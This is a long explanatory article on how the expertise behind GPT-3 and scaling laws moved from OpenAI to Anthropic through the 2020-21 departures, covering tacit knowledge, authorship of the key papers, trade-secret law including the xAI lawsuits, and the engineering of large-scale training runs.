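# How GPT-3 and scaling-law know-how moved from OpenAI to Anthropic

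## GPT-3, the departures from OpenAI and the idea of tacit knowledge

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude language models. It began in early 2021 with a group who had just left OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. By November 2026 its seven founders were leading one of the most valuable companies in the world, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026).

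Before they left OpenAI, members of the group had helped build GPT-3, the largest language model of its day. They had also measured how models improve as they grow and trained models on human preferences. In March 2024, a little over three years after its founding, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, a model in the same class as OpenAI's GPT-4. An obvious explanation for the speed is that the founders had done this kind of work before, but money, computing power and later hires are other possible explanations.

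### Language models and GPT-3

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of some real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. This process repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens.

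Loss measures how badly a model predicts. It is the average of −ln *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gives it 1/20 has a loss of 3.0.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A common approximation is

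C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and called the largest GPT-3. The formula gives a training compute of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, which one chip running continuously at a hundred trillion operations per second would take about a century to perform.

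GPT-3's design was close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. The main change was size, as GPT-3 was over 100 times larger (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021), and it could do things that GPT-2 mostly could not. Until then, getting good results from a language model on a particular task usually meant fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. GPT-3 could often manage with a few examples typed in ahead of the question, with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several, which was better than every specially trained system in Brown and colleagues' comparison. It did less well on Natural Questions, a harder set about detailed facts from Wikipedia, where it scored 29.9% and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 36.6%.

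GPT-3's loss curve probably mattered as much as its test scores to the people who went on to found Anthropic. Earlier work at OpenAI had produced a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or training compute. Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. A laboratory that trusted the curve could estimate how well a much bigger model would perform before paying to train it.

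Training at this size was also a hard engineering job. GPT-3 was too large for the memory of a single chip, so the team split it across many GPUs (graphics processors) in a cluster that Microsoft provided. They filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text for quality, which left 570 gigabytes. One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared work on this scale to large particle accelerator experiments, because it takes many people with different kinds of expertise.

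Mistakes in training GPT-3 were expensive to fix. The team had tried to remove from the training data any text that overlapped with the tests they planned to use, but a bug in the filter let some of it through. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured how the overlap affected the test results and published the model as it was. People who have already made such mistakes at another company's expense are useful to a new one.

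### The departures

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016 and by 2020 was its vice president of research. In December 2020, OpenAI's staff learned at an employee meeting that he was leaving. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure publicly on 29 December. The post credited Amodei with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and mentioned "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" who were planning a new project with him, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with them.

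Later reporting makes the parting look much colder. The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a book, and published part of the story in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, retells the meeting where seven people announced their exit. OpenAI promptly removed them from the call, shut off their email and locked their laptops remotely. The seven, who code-named the exit negotiations "The Divorce", had already discussed in a private Slack group which researchers to bring, where to find money and how many GPUs they would need.

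More people left over the following weeks, including Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. According to LinkedIn profiles, Joseph left in January 2021 and Askell in February. Anthropic introduced itself to the public on 28 May 2021, according to the online history *Neuron Makers*. It had a first round of funding and no product. In early June, Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* said that around 12 OpenAI research alumni had reportedly joined, besides Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela.

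Published counts of how many people left OpenAI differ, mainly because they count different things. Seven is the number of founders. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, used it in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), when she described a team of seven who moved over together. Adding Henighan, Mann, Joseph and Askell, whom the lists of seven leave out, brings the total to eleven. Tech Brew's figure implies about fourteen by June. Even "employee" is a slightly loose word here, since Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, signed the GPT-3 paper as a member of both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI. The larger counts are more useful for tracing know-how, because people who weren't founders could also know how to keep a training run going.

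### Why they left

The founders have explained many times why they left OpenAI, and have become blunter over the years, but they all have a stake in how the story is told. In the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Daniela Amodei spoke of wanting to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed with one another. Dario Amodei described the bet as scaling plus safety, and said that they had been trying to make it inside a larger organisation and came to want one devoted entirely to it. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) gives a similar account. In it, Dario Amodei named two beliefs that the group held more strongly than most of their colleagues: that models keep getting better with more compute, and that scaling alone does not give a model good values.

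Amodei said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* in late 2024 that it was false that the group left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He also denied that they had objected to commercialisation itself, since they had built the model that OpenAI commercialised. He said the disagreement was over how to do these things carefully and honestly. In an interview that The Decoder summarised, he attributed the departure to a loss of trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not to technical disagreements. Business Today (2026) reported that he told Bloomberg he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

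The journalist Karen Hao gives a different account in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. In her account, the central dispute was over catastrophic risk. Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation, and their concern about this risk changed how they saw Altman's conduct. His habit of telling people what they wanted to hear and his lack of openness about the Microsoft deal might have passed for ordinary executive behaviour, but Amodei saw them as a danger to humanity.

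Hao's and Amodei's accounts of the Microsoft deal are closer than they first appear. Amodei denies that the deal was the reason for the departures but concedes that there was a lot of discussion about how to do it, while Hao's complaint is about how Altman handled it. The sources do conflict on commercialisation. According to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, another Chinese retelling of Roose's article, Amodei did resent the decision to commercialise OpenAI and thought it betrayed the original purpose. 龙 also gives an example of how the distrust built up. During the private test of GPT-3, Altman sent Amodei a list of approved customers, and Amodei later claimed to have found a second, longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

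Ambition and injured pride also played a part in the departures. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by The Decoder, describes a struggle for control of the language model projects, in which Amodei apparently tried to keep Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, away from the work. Hagey also reports that Amodei felt left out, for instance from a meeting with Barack Obama.

These motives are hard to rank from outside. The founders had reasons to be gracious in 2022, when they were recruiting, and have reasons to be harsh now that they compete directly with OpenAI. The journalists rely heavily on people who took sides. But the quarrel affected who left, and therefore what Anthropic inherited. According to *Gods and Demons*, scaling laws and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer) both began at OpenAI as safety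 projects. The people most worried about safety were therefore often the same people who knew how to scale models up and steer them. A split over safety, or over trust in the people responsible for it, was always likely to take more of that expertise from OpenAI than a dozen random resignations would have.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

Brown and colleagues published many details of GPT-3, including that it had 96 layers, that it processed 3.2 million tokens at each training step, and that 60% of its training mix came from filtered web pages. If such details were enough to build a model like GPT-3, the departures from OpenAI would have made little difference to who could build one. The argument that they did make a difference rests on tacit knowledge, an older idea about skill.

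The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell." In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gives the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve whose curvature, for a given angle of lean, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi also describes a factory in Hungary that imported a machine for blowing light bulbs. The machine failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical one was working well in Germany.

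Know-how, or tacit knowledge, is the skill and judgement that people have but their papers do not fully convey. Codified knowledge is written down in papers, code or manuals, in a form that others can use without the writer's help. Codified knowledge is not always public, and OpenAI kept its internal training code private. 量子位 reports that the exit talks covered whether the people leaving could take internal research material with them.

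The best-known evidence that a lack of know-how can delay the spread of a technology comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. *The TEA Set* (1974) followed scientists trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Written descriptions were soon available. Collins visited the laboratories trying to build one and asked where each had got its information. None had succeeded from written sources alone, even when those included blueprints and detailed reports. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between laboratories.

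Collins described two further findings in *Changing Order* (1985). Nobody succeeded by learning from a go-between who had not built a laser, and contact with a successful builder, even a willing one, did not guarantee success. This was partly because the experts did not always know what mattered. For example, one of the electrical leads had to be short, and some people had built working lasers without realising this was one reason they worked.

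This study covers only a few laboratories and one device, so it should not carry too much weight. The Canadians also got their laser working with nobody to learn from. A capable team can rediscover tacit knowledge by trial and error if it has the time and money. This suggests that know-how affected how soon Anthropic built its models and how much it wasted on the way. It would be much harder to argue that the company could never have built them without that know-how.

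In one conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said things that both support and weaken the comparison between lasers and language models. He attributed Anthropic's advantages in training to "some boring matter of practice and trade craft" rather than any secret method. He compared the work to designing aircraft, where a blueprint might get you the next plane but the design team's habits matter more. That is close to Polanyi's view, though it is also what the head of a company with an experienced team might be expected to say. Yet Amodei described the founding insight about scaling, which was to make the network bigger and plot what happens, as "simple and stupid", something anyone could have done if told that it was important. A paper can convey an insight like that, and this one had been published by the end of 2020.

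The analogy with lasers is also weaker because software can be copied exactly, while two lasers built from the same drawing will differ slightly. A newcomer with the code, the data and the same kind of cluster could skip much of what Collins's scientists had to learn in person. A team without the code has to write its own and then work out why its training runs stall.

Other organisations also caught up. In the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei listed models like GPT-3 from DeepMind, Google and groups in China, South Korea and Israel, and remarked, "Seems like everyone has one nowadays." If most of those teams managed without anyone from the GPT-3 project, then experience of GPT-3 was not required to build something like it, though it may still have saved Anthropic months of work or a good deal of money. How much it saved depends on what unpublished knowledge the people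 who left OpenAI had, and on how quickly a well-funded team of newcomers could have worked it out.

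## Who moved, who stayed and what the leavers could take

The GPT-3 paper lists what each author contributed. The list was written in 2020, before any of them had a rival company to promote, so it is the best public guide to what each person who left had worked on. Eight of the paper's 31 authors were at Anthropic by the end of 2021: Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan, Ben Mann and Sam McCandlish.

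| Part of the work on GPT-3 | At Anthropic by the end of 2021 | Not at Anthropic by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the large models and training infrastructure, and splitting models across chips | Amodei, Brown, Mann | Dhariwal, Ryder, Wu, Ziegler |
| Pretraining experiments | Amodei, Brown, Mann | Ryder |
| Collecting and filtering training data | Mann | Radford |
| Predicting and analysing the effects of scale | Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish | None |
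| Test tasks and the software to run them | Amodei, Brown, Henighan, Kaplan, Mann, McCandlish | Sastry, Subbiah |
| Human evaluations | Askell | Sastry |
| Bias, misuse and policy | Clark | Agarwal, Herbert-Voss, Krueger |
| Early codebase, early model splitting and memory savings | None | Chen, Child, Dhariwal |
| Tuning the clusters for the largest models | None | Berner, Chess, Hesse, Litwin, Sigler, Winter |
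| Fast low-level code for the GPUs | None | Gray |

The table leaves out Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who advised several of the authors, and three people with narrower tasks.

Roughly speaking, Anthropic got the people who had decided what to train and then trained it, while OpenAI kept those who made the machines fast. Anthropic got three of the four people who ran pretraining experiments and everyone on the list who analysed scaling. It got none of the six who tuned OpenAI's clusters, nor Scott Gray, who wrote the routines that do the arithmetic quickly on each chip.

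Several of the eight did much the same jobs at the new company. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which Anthropic published in December 2021, ends with a similar list of contributions. McCandlish led pretraining, often with Kaplan. Brown led the work on training models across many chips, and Mann contributed to the core training infrastructure. Askell, who had run human evaluations of GPT-3 with Girish Sastry, now worked out what it should mean for an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic seems to have managed without OpenAI's cluster specialists by having much of its technical staff help with distributed training and with keeping the cluster stable.

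The split looks similar for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the paper that set out OpenAI's scaling laws. Five of its ten authors moved to Anthropic, including the two research leads, while most of those who had built the tools for the research stayed at OpenAI. Kaplan and McCandlish were the leads, Amodei had guided the research, and Henighan had run the experiments on LSTMs, an older type of network. Brown had worked with Rewon Child, Gray and Alec Radford to develop an optimised version of the transformer, the network design that GPT models use. Child, Gray and Radford did not join Anthropic, and neither did Jeffrey Wu and Benjamin Chess, who had prepared the text datasets with Radford.

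All ten scaling-paper authors also signed the GPT-3 paper, so the two counts overlap. If eight of the 31 GPT-3 authors had left at random, two or three on average would have come from the scaling group, and five or more would have done so only about one time in twenty. The numbers are small, so this is only weak evidence that the split drew disproportionately on people who studied scaling.

Author counts are a poor measure of skill. Each author counts once, whether they spent two years on the training code or a few weeks on one test. The lists also leave out some useful people. Brown and colleagues thanked "the entire OpenAI infrastructure and supercomputing teams", most of whom they did not name, as well as David Luan for early support in scaling up the project. Nicholas Joseph, who moved to Anthropic, was not an author of either paper, and neither were two of the company's founders, Daniela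 Amodei and Chris Olah. Nor do the lists show what people learned from one another. Someone who spent months running jobs on a cluster probably learned a fair amount about why clusters fail, even if somebody else tuned them.

### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI lost know-how only where nobody who stayed could do the same work as the leavers, and there were few such gaps. Nick Ryder, who had worked on the training infrastructure and the pretraining experiments with Brown, Mann and Amodei, stayed. OpenAI also kept some expertise in scaling analysis, even though everyone the table lists for that work went to Anthropic. In a press statement about GPT-3 for the 2020 NeurIPS conference, OpenAI described Ryder as focusing on "systems and empirical scaling for large language models".

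Radford and Sutskever stayed until 2024. Radford had developed the original GPT. Brown and colleagues credited him with first showing that language models can learn a task from a few examples, and with showing that weight decay, which discourages large parameter values, helped in training. Sutskever had argued early for scaling up such models. OpenAI also kept Chess, its engineering manager for supercomputing, and Christopher Berner, its head of compute. It could start its next project with the existing code, the data, the trained model and access to Microsoft's cluster.

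OpenAI probably lost mainly leadership and time. McCandlish had led a team that studied the principles behind scaling, and Amodei had been in charge of all research. A laboratory can replace them, but the replacements need time to learn the work and earn their colleagues' trust. Anthropic had people who had seen the whole process from planning to testing, but it had none of the equipment to repeat it.

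### The dispute over credit for GPT-3

How much Anthropic inherited depends partly on how central Amodei's group had been to GPT-3, and people disagree about that. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* puts Amodei near the centre of the story, though not at the beginning. In her account, Radford's work on the first GPT showed the idea was worth pursuing. Amodei was overseeing safety research at the time and wanted a language model that could have a meaningful conversation with people about their values, which the first GPT was too limited to do. The two men worked together on GPT-2. Radford collected a bigger dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models.

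Hao gives Amodei a bigger role in GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some preferred to scale up more gradually. In Hao's account, Amodei pushed hardest for GPT-3's size and got his way, but only with the support of Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman.

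Some critics of Anthropic in the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to AI safety research, take Hao's reporting further. They argue that Amodei's circle did more than anyone to speed up large language models, and so cannot claim to have put safety first. They note that four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the scaling-laws paper, and say that publishing it drew competitors' attention to the benefits of scale. In their view, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived years later without the group. This is a guess, and the critics concede that Sutskever officially directed the scaling of these models and that Radford shared the lead with Amodei.

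The founders also describe their own role as central. Amodei, for example, said they had built the model OpenAI commercialised. The critics agree that the group was important, but both sides have reasons to exaggerate this, because the critics want to assign blame and the founders want credit.

The contributions list is better evidence, since the whole team put their names to it. According to the list, Amodei "designed and led the research" and also worked on the infrastructure and the pretraining runs. Brown and Mann are the first two authors. But Prafulla Dhariwal wrote an early version of the codebase, and Child and Mark Chen developed an early version of the method for splitting the model across chips. None of these three went to Anthropic. The list supports the claim that the people who left led GPT-3, but gives little support to the idea that they started the GPT series or could have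 built GPT-3 on their own.

OpenAI's press statement, which carried Amodei's name, shared credit more generously than either side has since. It attributed GPT-3 to its 31 authors and "many others at OpenAI and elsewhere". It also included the remark that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling", which is hard to reconcile with the later claim by Anthropic's founders that they believed in scaling more firmly than most of their colleagues. The remark may only have been caution in front of the press, but it is still a reason to be careful with recollections from people who have since turned out to be right.

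### What could lawfully leave

OpenAI could not stop its researchers from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that restrains someone from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court held that even narrow non-compete clauses for employees are void. Courts in many other states will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, and an enforced one-year wait would have kept the researchers from working at Anthropic for most of 2021.

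But OpenAI owned much of what its staff had worked with. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because other people do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under both the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's statute, the owner can sue anyone who acquires a secret by improper means, or who discloses or uses it without permission. These laws would plausibly have covered OpenAI's training code, filtered datasets, confidential documents and GPT-3's weights, the model's 175 billion parameter values. Copyright also protected the code.

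An engineer who memorises a secret design and recreates it for a new employer can be liable just as if they had copied the file. But departing employees are free to take their general skill, meaning the competence that someone in their trade builds up through experience.

Brown and colleagues published the method they used to filter web pages for GPT-3. They trained a simple classifier to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia, from raw web pages, and kept mostly the pages that scored well. They then removed near-duplicate documents, which cut the data by about 10%. Anyone may use that method, and the raw pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. But OpenAI owned the filtered files and the program that produced them. Mann, who had worked on the filtering, could lawfully write a new filter at Anthropic. He would also have remembered that a bug in the team's filter for test questions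 affected long documents such as books, and would have known to check for it.

Brown and colleagues also published many of the training settings in May 2020. For example, they raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) steadily over the first 375 million tokens, and later lowered it to 10% of its peak. They started with small batches of 32,000 tokens and increased the batch size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens. The paper mostly leaves out which other settings the team tried and how those runs went wrong.

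Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, a trade secret can include the results of expensive research showing that a process does not work. A detailed record of OpenAI's failed experiments could therefore in principle have been a trade secret, but it is very hard to prove that someone avoided a mistake because of a confidential record and not because they were good at their job.

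OpenAI also could not have argued that its former staff would inevitably use its secrets, because California's courts reject that theory, known as inevitable disclosure. The federal act does not let a court bar someone from taking a job, and a court can set conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

OpenAI does not appear to have sued Anthropic or any of its founders over the departures. The lack of a suit does not show that nobody took anything improperly, because companies often settle such matters privately, and the exit talks reportedly covered internal research material. A claim now would probably be too late, since both statutes generally allow three years from when the owner discovered the misuse or should have.

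### The xAI lawsuits

The clearest recent test of these rules in the AI industry is a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed against OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they left for jobs at OpenAI. OpenAI, this time the hiring company, moved to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the supposed secrets.

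Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, agreed in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left xAI for OpenAI at about the same time. About as many people had left OpenAI for Anthropic five years earlier.

xAI made some serious allegations, including that two of the former employees had transferred source code to their personal devices, but Daily Journal quotes Lin as finding "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so". Courthouse News reports that two employees had also exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they took the information. Lin thought this was still not enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged a theft. She also worried that a ruling for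 xAI would put a company at legal risk whenever it hired someone who had improperly kept files from an old job, even if nobody claimed that the company had used them.

xAI's lawyers objected that they could not get evidence of encouragement until discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. It is a reasonable complaint, because messages between a recruiter and a candidate are rarely public. Lin did give xAI another chance, with a deadline of 17 March, as Tishler (2026) explains in an analysis of the ruling.

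On 15 June Lin dismissed the amended complaint too, this time for good, and called further attempts "futile", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). One of xAI's arguments was about a presentation that the engineer Xuechen Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin ruled that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any trade secrets in it, or that OpenAI had induced him to misappropriate them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports her view that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Such conversations are one of the main ways know-how spreads.

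Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator at Beck Reed Riden, said of the February ruling that hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing from one. She said xAI had to show that OpenAI had received and used the secrets. Proving use could have been even harder, and the firm's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the court never had to consider how xAI could have done so. A finished model is a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether its makers chose their training settings by experiment or got them from a rival.

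These are decisions by one trial judge about whether xAI had alleged enough to proceed, so they do not bind other courts. They protect the new employer, but not necessarily the employee. xAI separately sued a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI.

OpenAI could say that it didn't know what xAI's former staff had on their devices. Anthropic could hardly have claimed ignorance in 2021 if one of its founders had brought OpenAI's code along and used it, because the people who left OpenAI were largely the people running the new company. The founders therefore had a strong legal reason to write their own training code from the start, even though copying the old code would have been quicker.

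### Key people in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic now has its own staff and secrets to lose. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks to the business, and lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the notable ones. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz titled one section of his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People".

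Anthropic's founding group has held together for nearly six years, while OpenAI lost several of its leading researchers within five years of its founding. Under the plan in Anthropic's filing, all seven founders will belong to a company that holds a single special share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, although a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz notes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left.

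Know-how may be harder to take out of Anthropic than out of OpenAI. In 2020 the skill needed to train a large model was mostly in the heads of a few dozen people, who could lawfully take it with them when they left. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly carry out its research. To the extent that a model now does this work, the skill is in its weights, which belong to the company.

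## Experience of training models at GPT-3's scale

The few dozen people who knew how to train a very large model in 2020 had learned several different jobs, from filtering web pages to finding one faulty chip among thousands. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, describes some of these jobs in enough detail for an outsider to copy, but omits others almost entirely. Anthropic's founders had the biggest head start on the jobs that the paper omits.

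### Preparing the text

The classifier that filtered GPT-3's web pages gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1. The program then drew a random number and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 − *s*. With the random distribution that the team chose, the chance of keeping a page works out as

P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9

The team kept every page with a perfect score. They kept about 42% of pages that scored 0.9, about one in 38 that scored 0.5, and about one in 512 that scored 0. They let a few low-scoring pages through so that the model would see some unusual text. To remove near-duplicates, they compared short numerical fingerprints of the documents, because comparing every pair word by word would have taken far too long.

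They also didn't sample the sources in proportion to their size. Filtered web pages made up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the tokens used in training. Wikipedia made up less than 1% of the available tokens but 3% of those used in training, so the model was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over on average, but on less than half of the filtered web pages.

An outsider could rebuild most of this from the paper. The main gaps are the two collections of books, which Brown and colleagues describe only as "internet-based", and the reasons for the exact percentages. They say they sampled more heavily from sources they considered better, but report no experiments comparing mixtures.

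This stage is now commonly taught. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), for example, tell students to draw every batch from a fixed mixture of sources, because a model trained on the datasets one after another tends to forget the earlier ones.

### Splitting the model and the batch

GPT-3's training compute was

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23, because they count the parameters more exactly, as 174.6 billion. But memory is a problem before speed is. A chip in training has to hold much more than the parameters, and in a common set-up each parameter needs 16 bytes:

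- 2 bytes for the low-precision copy used in most of the arithmetic
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how to change the parameter to reduce the loss
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which Adam, the standard method for updating parameters, relies on

For 175 billion parameters, that comes to 2.8 terabytes. The larger version of Nvidia's V100, the type of chip OpenAI used, had 32 gigabytes of memory, so this training state alone would fill 88 chips. GPT-3 itself probably needed less, because Prafulla Dhariwal had found ways to save memory by doing all the training at low precision. The paper does not give the actual figure.

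Even the finished model takes up 350 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so it needs the memory of eleven such chips. In an August 2020 talk quoted by CEO Interviews, Tom Brown said that users of GPT-3 would need "a crazy distributed system to run it".

Engineers usually combine several ways of dividing the work. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication among a few chips, which should sit in the same machine because they have to exchange results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers, and each group passes its output to the next group. Data parallelism makes many copies of this arrangement, gives each copy a different share of the batch, and averages the gradients at the end of each step.

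Brown and colleagues report that they split GPT-3 across chips, both within matrix multiplications and between layers, and tried to minimise traffic between machines. They don't say how many chips shared a layer, how many stages the pipeline had or how many copies of the model they ran in parallel. These choices make a large difference to training speed.

Suppose that eight chips share each layer, and that GPT-3's 96 layers form a pipeline of 12 stages. One copy of the model then takes 96 chips, and a cluster of 10,000 chips can hold 104 copies. GPT-3's batch of 3.2 million tokens is about 1,560 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which leaves 15 sequences for each copy. At the start of every step the later stages wait for work to reach them, and at the end the earlier stages have nothing left to do. With *p* stages and *m* sequences sent through one at a time, the share of time that chips spend idle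 is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

which here is 11/26, or 42%. With only 5,000 chips, each copy would get 30 sequences and the idle share would fall to 27%. Doubling the cluster from 5,000 to 10,000 chips would therefore make training only about 1.6 times as fast.

A bigger batch would fill the gaps, but past a certain size the model learns little more from the extra text. The GPT-3 team estimated that size by measuring how much the gradients from different pieces of text differed. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei had developed this method with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018, and all three went to Anthropic. It would have been hard to choose a good arrangement without understanding both networks and the statistics of learning.

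### Keeping the chips busy

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time when they wait for data from memory or from other chips, when the pipeline has gaps, and when one slow machine holds up the rest. The length of a run is

time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A V100 can in theory perform 125 trillion low-precision operations per second. At 20% utilisation, 10,000 of them would finish GPT-3's training in 14.6 days, and at 40% in 7.3 days. At an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour, the 3.5 million chip-hours needed at 20% utilisation would cost about $5.3 million, and training at 40% would cost about $2.6 million.

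The higher of these costs is close to an estimate from Nicholas Joseph, who now leads pretraining at Anthropic. He put GPT-3's training cost at about $5 million, according to bigdegenenergy's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), an automated summary of an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. He thought this was a lot for an individual but manageable for a well-funded company.

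Brown and colleagues do not report GPT-3's chip utilisation, chip count or training time. The podcast Latent Space puts utilisation at about 21% for GPT-3, 46% for PaLM (a large model Google trained in 2022) and 60–70% for the best runs today. If the GPT-3 figure is right, OpenAI's team had managed to train a very large model but was still far from doing so efficiently.

Utilisation matters more to a company with fewer chips. At 20% utilisation, training GPT-3 on 1,000 V100s would take 146 days. Doubling the utilisation would save 73 days, compared with one week on 10,000 V100s. If a mistake ruined the run halfway through, the company with 1,000 chips would lose more than two months.

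### Loss spikes and hardware faults

During a healthy run the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Sometimes it suddenly jumps, and it doesn't always come back down. The usual remedy is to restart from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the whole training state, and either lower the learning rate or skip the batches that came just before the jump.

Finding the cause is harder. It could be a learning rate that is too high, strange text, a rounding error, a bug in the code that combines the gradients, or a chip that has started producing wrong results without reporting a fault. These can all look much the same on the loss curve, but changing the learning rate will not fix a broken chip.

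Brown and colleagues published several of their safeguards. One was to shrink the gradient whenever its overall size exceeded 1.0, so that no single batch could change the model too much. They also changed a setting in Adam, which keeps a running average of the size of recent gradients and takes smaller steps when that average is high. The standard setting of 0.999 averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, but the GPT-3 team used 0.95, which averages over about 20. Adam therefore reacts faster when gradients suddenly grow, which probably makes spikes less likely.

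The paper gives the number 0.95 without explaining it. Anyone could copy the setting, but a team whose loss had just jumped would want to know which other values OpenAI had tried and what had happened. The paper credits Aditya Ramesh with experiments on loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number so that tiny gradients don't round to zero, but doesn't describe his results. It also doesn't report whether GPT-3's loss ever spiked, how often hardware failed, or how many times the team had to restart.

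Hardware must have failed fairly often on a cluster of that size. If each chip, with its share of the cables and power supplies, fails once in five years, then 10,000 chips will have a failure every 4.4 hours. All of the chips work in step, so one failure stops the whole job. Engineers therefore save checkpoints regularly, but each save takes time too. A standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is

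√(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes two minutes, the formula gives an interval of about 32 minutes between saves, and a failure would destroy 16 minutes of work on average. The formula leaves out the time it takes to find what broke, which can be much longer.

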